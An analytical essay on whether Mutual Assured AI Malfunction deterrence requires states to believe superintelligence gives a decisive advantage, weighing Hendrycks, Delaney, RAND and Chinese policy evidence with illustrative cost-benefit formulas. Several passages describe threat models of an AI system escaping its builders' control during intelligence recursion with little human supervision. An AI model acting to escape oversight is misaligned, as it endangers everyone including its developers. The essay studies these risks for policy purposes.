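# Does MAIM deterrence require states to believe superintelligence is decisive?

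## What MAIM is and what it assumes states believe

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of how states developing artificial intelligence deter each other from building superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, for themselves alone. According to the theory, a government that tries to do this should expect rival governments to sabotage the project, and this expectation will make it hold back. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without suffering devastation in return.

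Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced MAIM in March 2025, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They opposed a government-backed crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to get the United States to superintelligence first. They wrote that such a plan "assumes that rivals will acquiesce" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), and they did not expect rivals to do so. Besides deterrence, they want states to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and to stay competitive in AI economically and militarily.

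The threat of sabotage is credible only if governments see a rival's project as dangerous enough to act against. The strongest view a government could take is that superintelligence is decisive, meaning that sole possession of it would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could mount significant resistance. Critics doubt that governments believe this, but a weaker belief may be enough to make the threat credible.

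### The argument in order

MAIM starts from the threat that one state's sole possession of superintelligence would pose to all the others. A superintelligence could do weapons research, and its owner might develop weapons that nobody else could counter. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put less weight on any single superweapon than on the owner's ability to develop and field new breakthroughs faster than its rivals. Promises of restraint would do little to reassure those rivals. In their example, Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

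American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, as two critics quoted in that essay point out, but Hendrycks expects intelligence recursion to turn a small lead into a very large one. Intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors, and he and Khoja single it out as an activity worth deterring because of this effect. Hendrycks illustrated it soon after publication in a Lawfare podcast interview with Kevin Frazier, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025). He asked listeners to picture a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. That would multiply the company's research labour by 50,000. The figures are an illustration, not a forecast, and they don't show how much of the extra labour would turn into progress.

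MAIM also assumes that states have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are large, hot and hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A state could fix some of this, but only slowly, and it would lose ground in the race by doing so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less sure how well sabotage would work. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, he argues that it might delay a project by only a few months, and that it should get harder as companies defend themselves in earnest and AI systems take over more of the work and the error checking.

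*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that states with both the motive and the means to attack a rival's AI project will do so. It calls such an attack a "maiming attack" and arranges a state's options on an escalation ladder, which rises from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on AI facilities and finally wider hostilities not confined to AI. Hendrycks told Frazier that physical strikes would be "pretty needless". A state that escalates slowly shows its rival how worried it is and leaves time to negotiate before either gets near the top of the ladder.

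Deterrence comes only in the last step, where states that foresee the sabotage will not make the bid because they expect to lose the project before it pays off. The earlier steps describe a world with a lot of sabotage, in which states might still race.

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, summarizes the argument in three steps, with the United States as the racing state (the one whose project others fear) and China as the threatened state (the one that might sabotage it). First, China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Second, that expectation will lead China to take maiming actions. Third, the United States will respond by backing down rather than risk a world war. The roles could be reversed, and a state can occupy both at once. The first step is about what China expects, not what superintelligence can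 do, so if China does not expect disempowerment, the later steps do not follow, however dangerous the American project really is.

### How this differs from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks told Frazier that the acronym was largely there to allude to MAD, but MAIM resembles MAD less than the name suggests. Under MAD, the prospect of nuclear retaliation restrains an attacker, whereas MAIM relies on prevention. Hendrycks and Khoja write that superintelligence projects would be disrupted "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats", and they compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur therefore does not have to be identifiable, because the risk of losing the project can deter a government that has no idea who would be responsible.

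Earlier descriptions of MAIM are not always consistent with this. The conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions a "retaliatory response", and its companion article in Time, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes a rival's destabilizing project as provoking "retaliation". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* says the dynamic "mirrors" MAD. The later account by Hendrycks and Khoja is the better one to use, because a project under construction has not yet attacked anyone.

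MAIM also threatens a smaller penalty than MAD, since the aggressor would lose an AI programme, if all goes to plan, rather than its cities. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state which halts its own programme loses essentially as much as one whose rivals wreck it, so the threat may give it little reason to halt. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway, because that state must spend heavily on protecting its project and may choose less risky methods. This is a reasonable case that MAIM could slow a state down, which is less than MAIM was originally meant to do.

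For the question of belief, the most important change is from retaliation to prevention. A government deciding whether to retaliate has to establish that an attack has happened. It can get this wrong, and there were false alarms during the Cold War, but it already knows what nuclear weapons do. Under MAIM, a government has to decide whether to sabotage a rival's AI project based on a forecast about a machine that does not exist yet. If the theory is right, it would be too late to respond once the machine had demonstrated its power, so the government has to act on conviction, without the kind of evidence it would have in the nuclear case.

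### Where belief enters the text

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its AI project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". Sabotage therefore depends on what rivals believe about a project, so they could sabotage a harmless one or leave a lethal one alone. It takes only one rival, such as Russia or China, to hold this belief. That rival doesn't have to be certain of defeat, since "unacceptable risk" could cover a modest chance of something terrible.

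Shortly afterwards, *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the arrangement needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, and that "all that is necessary" is for states collectively to recognize their strategic situation. This condition is much harder to meet than the one in the sentence about any single rival. Sabotage needs one convinced government, while a stable standoff, on the paper's account, needs several governments to reach the same understanding of a technology that none of them has seen.

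MAIM's proponents have given different answers about whether states already hold the beliefs it assumes. *Superintelligence Strategy* says in its abstract that MAIM "already describes" the strategic picture AI superpowers face, but in an answer to a question at the end, it says the dynamic "may soon exist". In Time, they expect MAIM to become the default regime "as nations wake up to this possibility", which implies that nations had not yet done so. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks said he was describing "where the world might be at later" and did not think China was paying attention to the idea. He expected that, as AI became more salient, important decision makers would adopt what Schmidt calls the San Francisco school, the view that AI is very powerful and that mass automation may arrive this decade.

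These statements are consistent if the abstract's present tense refers only to what states can do. The abstract bases its claim about MAIM on the relative ease of sabotaging an AI project, and states could indeed sabotage each other's projects in 2025. That they would see a reason to was a prediction. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to conceding this. They grant that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, but answer that norms adapt to strategic realities, as they did with nuclear weapons: MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. The comparison is apt, but norms about nuclear weapons changed after two atomic bombs had been used.

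The ambiguity also affects what kind of claim MAIM is. Delaney distinguishes descriptive MAIM, the claim that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone, from normative MAIM, the claim that people should try to bring about a slow, joint advance under that threat. If governments do not come to hold the belief in time, the descriptive claim fails, but the normative claim can still hold because persuading governments can be part of the programme. Delaney lists raising China's awareness of the risks among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might pursue. Hendrycks, asked how Washington had received the paper, said that "the main thing is socializing it".

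### What a rival has to fear

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two separate reasons for rivals to fear a state racing to build superintelligence. The first is domination, in which the state keeps control of its superintelligence and uses it against them. The second is loss of control, in which the AI system escapes the state or company that built it and endangers everybody, including the builder. Recursion, in which AI systems design other AI systems, makes loss of control more likely because humans would be supervising very little. A Time article combines the two fears in a scenario where Beijing is about to reach superintelligence first, and American security would be under existential threat whether or not Beijing could control what it was building.

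In this argument, a state racing to build superintelligence either keeps control of it or loses control, and its rivals are in danger either way. They can therefore conclude that they must act without knowing whether the system can be controlled. But both cases assume that the system will be extraordinarily powerful. A government that expects AI to be a useful and fairly ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet, has no reason to think it faces this dilemma.

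The two fears are also less alike than they appear in the argument. A government that fears only loss of control does not believe superintelligence is decisive, because it does not think anyone will win. It fears its own projects as much as its rival's, so it has a reason to want everyone to slow down. A government that fears domination, by contrast, can respond by sabotaging the leader or by trying to catch up.

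*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two degrees of domination, "subnuclear dominance" and "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance would win any contest below the nuclear threshold, but its rivals could still use their nuclear weapons. A state with a strategic monopoly would have overcome those weapons too. Hendrycks told Frazier that this might happen, for example, through AI that makes the oceans transparent enough to locate nuclear submarines, AI that tracks mobile missile launchers, or a breakthrough in missile defence. Delaney sets out two reasons to doubt it. States can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable an entire arsenal would probably miss some of it, potentially leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation.

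Only strategic monopoly is decisive in the full sense. Under subnuclear dominance, weaker states could expect to lose any conventional war, but they could still make an invasion of their homeland suicidal. So a Chinese or Russian planner might be very alarmed by an American superintelligence while remaining confident that their country could retaliate with nuclear missiles. Even a state with a decisive advantage could suffer significant losses by using it. Delaney reserves "overwhelming strategic advantage" for a lead that lets a state get its way with negligible losses, and suggests that a state with only a decisive advantage might find that disempowering China was not worth the losses. Defence ministries might not count on that restraint.

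### Four beliefs that the debate runs together

Talk of whether "states believe" in superintelligence tends to merge several things that can come apart:

1. The threatened state's belief about the danger: a rival's project, if it continues, will lead to something bad enough to justify sabotage.
2. The racing state's belief about the prize: getting to superintelligence first is worth a great deal, and perhaps worth great risks.
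3. The racing state's belief that the threat is real: a rival would act against the project, and the action would either succeed or lead to a wider war.
4. Common knowledge of all this: each side knows it, knows that the other side knows it, and so on.

A state sabotages a rival's AI project because it believes the project is dangerous, but deterrence depends on the rival believing that the state will carry out the sabotage. If the racing government took the warnings for a bluff, it would go ahead with the project even if the threatened state were convinced of the danger and ready to act. Mowshowitz calls this a central failure mode, in which the threat is "real but not believed".

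Belief that superintelligence is decisive also works against deterrence, because the more decisive it looks to the racing state, the more punishment that state should be willing to risk for it. If both governments came to believe this at once, the threatened state would be readier to sabotage and the racing state would be readier to continue despite the threat. It is unclear from the argument so far which effect is larger. Delaney notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI development in the United States. A rival could therefore see a bid for dominance in those companies' work even if the US government had never thought about gaining a decisive advantage.

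Commentators agree that some kind of common knowledge is necessary but differ on what it must cover. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* attributes deterrence to "mutual awareness" that a bid for dominance would set off a dangerous escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues say the readiness to maim must be common knowledge. Mowshowitz sets a more demanding condition, that everyone must "feel the superintelligence" and be confident that at least one other major player feels it, that another state will try to stop them, and that the attempt would either succeed or end in total war.

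Deterrence seems to depend more on whether the racing state believes its rival's threat than on whether it believes superintelligence is decisive. An American administration that thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still cancel a project that Beijing had threatened to sabotage, if it believed that China sincerely feared superintelligence and could carry out the threat. However, sincerity is hard to show from a distance. States also normally keep their means of sabotage secret, and a capability can't deter a state that doesn't know about it.

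## How strong the belief must be for the threat to work

A government can have good reason to sabotage a rival's AI project without being sure that the project is dangerous. How sure it needs to be depends on what the attack would cost and how much good it would do. The following inequality is an illustration with invented numbers, not a formula from the MAIM literature. The threatened state attacks if

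p × d × L > C

Here p is the probability that government assigns to the project causing a disaster, and L is the loss it would then suffer. d is the share of that loss the attack would avert, and C is the attack's expected cost, including any escalation.

Suppose that domination by the rival counts as a loss of 100. A covert cyberattack that sets the project back a little might avert a tenth of that loss and cause the attacker a loss of 1, so it is worthwhile if p exceeds 0.10. A military strike might avert half the loss but cause the attacker a loss of 40, equivalent to a 40% chance of a war as bad as domination, so it is worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.80. If the government is instead certain of a lasting disadvantage that counts as a loss of 20, the covert attack is still worthwhile but the strike is not.

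| Attack | d | C | Belief needed if L = 100 | Benefit against cost if L = 20 and p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.1 | 1 | p above 0.10 | 2 against 1: attack |
| Military strike | 0.5 | 40 | p above 0.80 | 10 against 40: do not attack |

Patell and Guest (2026) use a model with nearly the same structure in *Demonstrating Restraint*. A state whose rival is about to gain a decisive advantage can fight now, at cost c, or wait and risk a loss of V_B. It fights if p exceeds c/V_B, where p is the chance that a rival with peaceful intentions today will be aggressive by the time it has the advantage. They leave out d, in effect assuming that a preventive war removes the danger completely. If c is 40 and V_B is 100, their threshold would be 0.40, but it would double to 0.80 if the strike were only half effective.

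### Strikes need near-certainty, sabotage does not

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments will be sure enough to act. They argue that the United States and China would have to accept the theoretical possibilities of superintelligence "at a very high level of confidence" before reacting with hostility. They also point out that it is hard to tell how quickly superintelligence would become a decisive military advantage, especially for a state whose own AI is not far behind.

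For military strikes this looks right, and the figure of 0.80 may understate the difficulty, because p combines several beliefs. Patell and Guest list three things an adversary of the United States might doubt: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. A government that was 80% confident of each, given the ones before it, would put the probability of all three at only 51%. To get past 80% overall, it would need to be about 93% confident of each. This is also why Patell and Guest think partial reassurance could help a lot, since a rival that still has some doubt about any of the three may stay below the threshold for war.

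Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND reach a compatible conclusion in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They judge the probability of war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, to be low in absolute terms. In a passage quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, they say a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages from AGI, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable lead for whoever gets there first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. But they add that states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban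 missile crisis, if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Visible signs of such an explosion could therefore raise p in the inequality from a modest figure to a very high one.

Covert sabotage requires a weaker belief. A government that gave each of Patell and Guest's three propositions a 50% chance would put the danger at 12.5%, which is enough to justify the low-risk attack in the example. Wildeford and Delaney's claim is fair for the case they were writing about, in which a state has to be willing to risk war, but a state can do a good deal of damage without that willingness.

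A state might sabotage a rival's AI projects even without believing that a decisive advantage is possible. A reader commenting on Delaney's later review of the debate argued that China's instinct to keep strategic parity is probably enough to make it weaken or steal from American AI projects, although it might not escalate far without the fear of suddenly losing its sovereignty. The reader put the chance of low-level sabotage at about 95% and of direct strikes at about 20%. The table's case of a lasting disadvantage fits this pattern, because a loss of 20 justifies the covert attack but falls far short of justifying the strike.

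Other work gives the parity argument some support. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", which is a weaker trigger than the prospect of domination. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake, though preparing an attack is far short of launching one. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotage is the dominant policy even before he adds any "wonder weapons" to the model. This result holds for the payoffs Root chose, in a game played only once. It is also a bad result for MAIM, because in this equilibrium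 both sides sabotage each other and neither is deterred.

The low threshold for belief also depends on covert sabotage remaining effective and carrying a small expected loss for the state that uses it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If such warnings raised the expected loss from 1 to 5, the state would need to put the danger above 50%, and at 10 even certainty would not be enough. Better defences have a similar effect by reducing d. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry about a future in which AI projects can resist cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then rest only on the threat of missile attack, which requires the strongest belief and which they consider dangerously unstable.

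### Fear of losing control as a substitute

In the inequality, p is the chance of disaster from any cause. A government might think the United States has only a 3% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over it, but a 12% chance of building an AI system that nobody can control. On the figures above, the 12% risk alone would justify covert sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a rival's misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) as a separate possible motive for sabotage. The risk of losing control also gives more states a motive. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even the allies of a state that began an intelligence recursion would have cause for grave concern.

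Fear of human extinction could also lower the threshold for a strike. If a government regards extinction as four times as bad as subjugation by a rival, L becomes 400, and a strike is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.20.

A state that fears domination gains from any delay, because it can use the time to catch up. But d, the share of the loss that a strike averts, is much lower for a state that fears loss of control, unless somebody uses the time to make AI safer or negotiate a halt. Otherwise another developer, possibly one in the state's own country, may build the same system a year later. If d were only 0.1, then even with L at 400 and complete certainty, the benefit would be 40, no more than the cost. Fear of losing control can therefore replace belief in decisiveness as a motive, but it makes sabotage worthwhile mainly for a government that is prepared to restrain its own projects too.

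### What it takes to stop the racing state

So far this only explains sabotage. For deterrence to work, the threat must also persuade the racing state to hold back, and David Abecassis doubts that it would. His *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, tests MAIM against seven conditions from general deterrence theory. Three concern the red line: the racing state must be unable to reach its goal without crossing it, and its rival must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. The racing state must also believe that its rival has the capability and the will to carry out the threat. The threatened harm must exceed the net gain from racing. Finally, the racing state's leaders must respond to costs and benefits, though they need not be perfectly rational.

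Abecassis thinks red lines are MAIM's biggest weakness, but belief in decisiveness comes in with the comparison of harm and gain. The greater the prize seems, the harder the racer is to deter. A second illustrative formula, again with invented numbers, gives the value of racing as

(1 − s) × g × V − K

where s is the chance that sabotage succeeds, g is the racer's confidence that it would win if left alone, V is the prize and K is the cost of racing, including any punishment. If holding back is worth zero, the state races whenever the total is positive. With s = 0.3, V = 100 and K = 20, a racer with even odds of winning (g = 0.5) values the attempt at +15 and goes ahead. At g = 0.2 the value is −6, and it holds back. But if that second government comes to think the prize is worth 200, its total rises to +8 and it races after all.

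Holding back may itself have a negative value. A government might value it at −10 if it expects its rival to then reach superintelligence first, which would make even a race worth −6 the better choice. Abecassis similarly argues that leaders have an extraordinarily strong motive to race if they think a rival might win, or if they see superintelligence as the only route to lasting security.

Sabotage would have to be much more reliable to outweigh all this. In the example with even odds of winning, s would have to rise from 0.3 to more than 0.6 before the racer held back, and with a prize of 200 it would have to exceed 0.8. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be that reliable. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI hardware is more varied and more widely distributed. In the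 tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both without stopping either. He admits that this is a limited sample, and players in an exercise don't face real losses. Still, delay seems a weak penalty for a state that thinks it is competing for world dominance. He concludes that MAIM would probably have to threaten things other than the AI project. This would be deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the racer suffer, rather than deterrence by denial, which threatens to make its attempt fail. He expects deterrence by punishment to carry a much greater risk of escalation.

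Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a racer that finishes before its rival attacks could use its superintelligence to prevent the attack, so it has a reason to speed up as it nears the end. If he is right, s falls just as the racer gets close to superintelligence.

Risk aversion and fear of losing control both help MAIM. Governments are often risk-averse, as Abecassis grants. The race worth +15 on average has only a 35% chance of ending in victory, and a cautious government might decline a 65% chance of losing 20. The racer's confidence can also fall for reasons unrelated to sabotage. A government that doubts it could control a superintelligence should lower g, since it gains nothing from a system that escapes. So although believing superintelligence is decisive makes a state harder to deter, fearing loss of control makes it easier.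 Root finds in his last model that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) likewise uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, depending on variables such as the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the outcome is.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat makes even a determined racer pay for protection. For example, a racer with s = 0.3 and g = 0.5 would spend up to 10 on defences that cut s to 0.1. If it spent the full 10, it would be no better off than before and would have 10 fewer units for research. They add that if the racer fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate, its rivals at least learn what they are dealing with. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that, in practice, a state expecting a robust response would race whatever the consequences.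 That prediction depends on how large the racer thinks the prize is, and their own claim that superintelligence would let its owner completely dominate its rivals implies a very large one.

Belief that superintelligence is decisive encourages sabotage but discourages restraint, and which effect is greater depends on how high the stakes are. Suppose a threatened state puts the danger at 50%, and the stakes for both sides rise together. The state will strike if the loss exceeds 160. If a strike has a 50% chance of success and adds 40 to the racer's costs, and the racer otherwise has even odds of winning, the racer will hold back when the prize is below 240. Between 160 and 240, the threat of a strike is credible and sufficient to deter the racer. Below that range the threat is a bluff, and above it the racer goes ahead and is struck. These inputs are made up, and others could eliminate the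 range altogether, but MAIM's proponents need to worry about governments believing too strongly that superintelligence is decisive, as well as too weakly.

### Delaney's estimate

In his December 2025 review, Delaney estimates the probability of each of the three steps in the MAIM argument. He sees a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party loses power or China ceases to be a great power. He expects Chinese awareness of AI to grow greatly, though China's establishment may still find ideas about decisive advantage difficult to accept. If China does expect disempowerment, he sees a 60% chance that it takes effective action, because the strategic logic is strong but starting such a campaign would be psychologically and institutionally hard. If China acts, he sees a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplied together, these estimates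 give about a 25% chance that all three steps occur.

These estimates are Delaney's judgements, and the first is easy to dispute. The reader who made the parity argument would put it at 90% rather than 70%, which raises the total to 32%. Another commenter was significantly more sceptical than Delaney but gave no number. If the first estimate were 30%, for example, the total would be 11%. The first reader's figure is higher partly because he or she was estimating whether China would be worried enough to sabotage American AI, which it could be without expecting to be disempowered. Delaney's total leaves out sabotage for the sake of parity, so it may be too low as a forecast of sabotage.

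The 70% is Delaney's confidence that China will come to believe in the danger, whereas p is the probability China itself assigns to the disaster. The two are connected because he expects China to escalate further the more strongly it believes in the danger. If China only half believed in it, China might loosely satisfy the first premise but never go beyond minor cyberattacks. Delaney treats the premises as largely independent when he multiplies their probabilities, but he notes that China may be less willing to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

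He sets a modest test of success, a delay of at least six months to American AI development. He includes this delay in the second premise, so on his figures Chinese attacks have a 42% chance of causing it, even before considering whether the United States would back down. But the second premise would be false if the threat were so convincing that the United States never raced and China never had to attack, even though MAIM would have worked as intended.

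## Whether governments believe it

A government could follow AI research closely and still doubt that superintelligence would be decisive. Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons. AI might keep advancing gradually, so that no country gets far ahead. A country that did fall behind could probably steal the leader's model, because a trained model is a set of files that spies can copy. And a country that could neither keep up nor steal the model could probably still protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate.

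In April 2025, they put China about six months behind the United States. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models open to the public. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Neither study covers unreleased models, which a rival's intelligence service would worry about most.

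Mazarr also doubts that superintelligence would be decisive, because he expects it to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country an absolute advantage. Some fields, such as biology and strategic decision making, may be too complex for more intelligence to yield proportionate gains. Even where AI makes discoveries, people still have to validate them and manufacture products based on them, which he thinks will often take years.

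In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an intelligence recursion could widen a small lead. They point out that most frontier AI companies are planning for one, and quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". As a hypothetical example, if a recursion made research ten times faster and the leader began one three months before its rival, the leader would have done 30 months of research at the old pace by the time the rival began. A reader defending MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article counts stealing a model as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the capability gap, which would make theft part of MAIM rather than an objection to it.

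This is a good answer to the point about small gaps, but it doesn't address Mazarr's point about manufacturing. Three months is very little time to build missile defences or a sensor network for finding submarines, and the rival would then be starting its own recursion. The leader would need a faster way to hold the rival back while building these systems, most plausibly a cyberattack. That could work, but it is another step that could fail. An informed government could therefore take decisiveness seriously and still be far from certain of it. On the illustrative figures used earlier, it would have enough reason for covert sabotage but not for a military strike.

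### The dispute over awareness

Governments may not have thought about any of this. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a bias towards the status quo leads people to regard training a large model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable, whereas MAIM requires governments to start regarding the training run as the hostile act. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither side "seems to be thinking this way". He says American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. According to most of the reports he has seen, Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, and they consider the spread of AI through the economy as important as having the best model. He accepts that both sides could change their minds if a single, profound threshold became apparent.

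In the spring of 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel in Washington why AI had not already done more to destabilize relations between the United States and China. He said that in Xi Jinping's place, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, reports that the question went largely unanswered. Rinehart's own explanation is that China is competing toward a different goal, which is to use AI throughout its economy.

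Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics underestimate national security establishments. They point to agencies' routine spying and preparations for sabotage, and write that many American analysts already know the argument about superintelligence and that "we should assume" Chinese analysts are just as alert. In their view, norms would then follow the strategic facts. But they give no evidence about the Chinese analysts, and leaders may not believe an argument just because their analysts know it. Their point about routine work also weakens their case here, because if agencies prepare sabotage against rivals whatever the stakes, such preparations would not show that anybody believes superintelligence is decisive.

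The absence of visible sabotage is weak evidence of disbelief too. Sabotage is usually secret, and a company might mistake a corrupted training run for an engineering failure. A government might believe in the danger but fear escalation, or think that superintelligence is still too far off to justify the risk. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing already believes superintelligence is decisive. If there would be no visible sabotage 70% of the time when a government holds that belief, and 95% of the time when it doesn't, seeing none should lower the observer's estimate only to about 24%.

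The absence of open threats is stronger evidence, because a threat has to reach the other side to deter it. If a government that held the belief would stay silent only 30% of the time, silence would lower the same credence to about 12%. The inputs are guesses, and a government could deliver its threats in private. It could also be waiting until the danger is closer. If so, today's silence is weak evidence about Delaney's 70% estimate, which concerns what China will come to expect.

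### What Chinese officials have said

Official texts are better evidence of what a government believes than silence is, but they can express three different beliefs. A government can think that AI matters enormously for growth and national power without seeing a rival's AI as a security threat. It can also see such a threat without thinking that the rival could become unbeatable, and only this last belief amounts to believing that superintelligence is decisive.

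In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to the official readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi called AI a strategic technology leading a new scientific and industrial revolution. He wanted China to "win superiority" in it, to master high-end chips and to be "strongly oriented toward applications". He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and said AI must remain controllable. These remarks show that Xi thinks AI matters a great deal. To address the risks, he listed laws, monitoring and emergency response, which are measures a government uses to regulate its own industry.

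Two American think tanks drew opposite conclusions from the session. Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, took it as confirmation that Beijing puts adoption ahead of AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* treats the same speech as a tacit endorsement of AGI, and says Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity". The Chinese phrase means something closer to seizing an early opportunity, so the word "decisive" is not good evidence of Xi's view. The translation of Xinhua's readout uses "seize this critical moment", and the Jamestown article elsewhere translates the phrase as "gaining the upper hand".

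Jamestown also cites evidence beyond that speech. Beijing's municipal government and the science ministry backed a research institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 the city adopted measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI". In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through science, industry and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Jamestown argues that the Chinese government regards frontier research and adoption as supporting each other, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other. This is a fair criticism of Rinehart, whose evidence includes a description of delegates at the 2024 National People's Congress who thought AGI was a distant goal. That was before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and made the frontier look much closer. But Jamestown calls the capabilities in the AI+ plan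 "AGI-adjacent", and some of Jamestown's other evidence concerns general-purpose models for use in factories.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, raises the same translation problem. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) disagree about one of its goals. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society reads it as exploring the development of artificial general intelligence. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, translates the phrase as "general-purpose AI", meaning a tool with many uses and not a machine with humanlike intelligence. She adds that the term is missing from the government's 2026 work report, which suggests a goal for later years. Under either translation, AI has become a higher priority. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, and notes its language about winning the "strategic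 initiative" in fierce international competition.

Even on Triolo's translation, the plan would show only that Beijing wants AGI. China could want it to raise productivity, or because the Americans want it, without thinking that whoever gets there first wins. The same is true of Chinese companies. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive said AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) summarizes an NBC News report that presented this as a challenge to the idea that China cares only about applications. The report helps correct that idea about Chinese industry, but Alibaba's ambitions are not state policy.

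Xi restated his position in July 2026, in his first keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, presenting openness as central to China's approach. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, infers that Beijing "implicitly rejects" the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference, found that Chinese labs define AGI as AI smart enough to do human work and see it as one long-term goal among several. Both observations are evidence that Beijing doesn't see superintelligence as decisive. But a country slightly behind has good reason to say in public that small leads don't matter, whatever its leaders think. Graylin also notes press reports that Beijing was considering restricting exports of its most capable models, which suggests that some officials regard them as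 strategic assets.

The accounts from Shanghai conflict on loss of control, the other possible motive for sabotage. Graylin writes that regulators are mainly concerned with politically sensitive content, and that proposals framed around loss of control are unlikely to get far. Triolo calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking, and heard a leading safety researcher joke that they "could have been written by me". Later events somewhat support Triolo's account. In September the Cyberspace Administration of China published a new AI governance framework that lists "loss of control" as a core risk, though it is guidance and not law.

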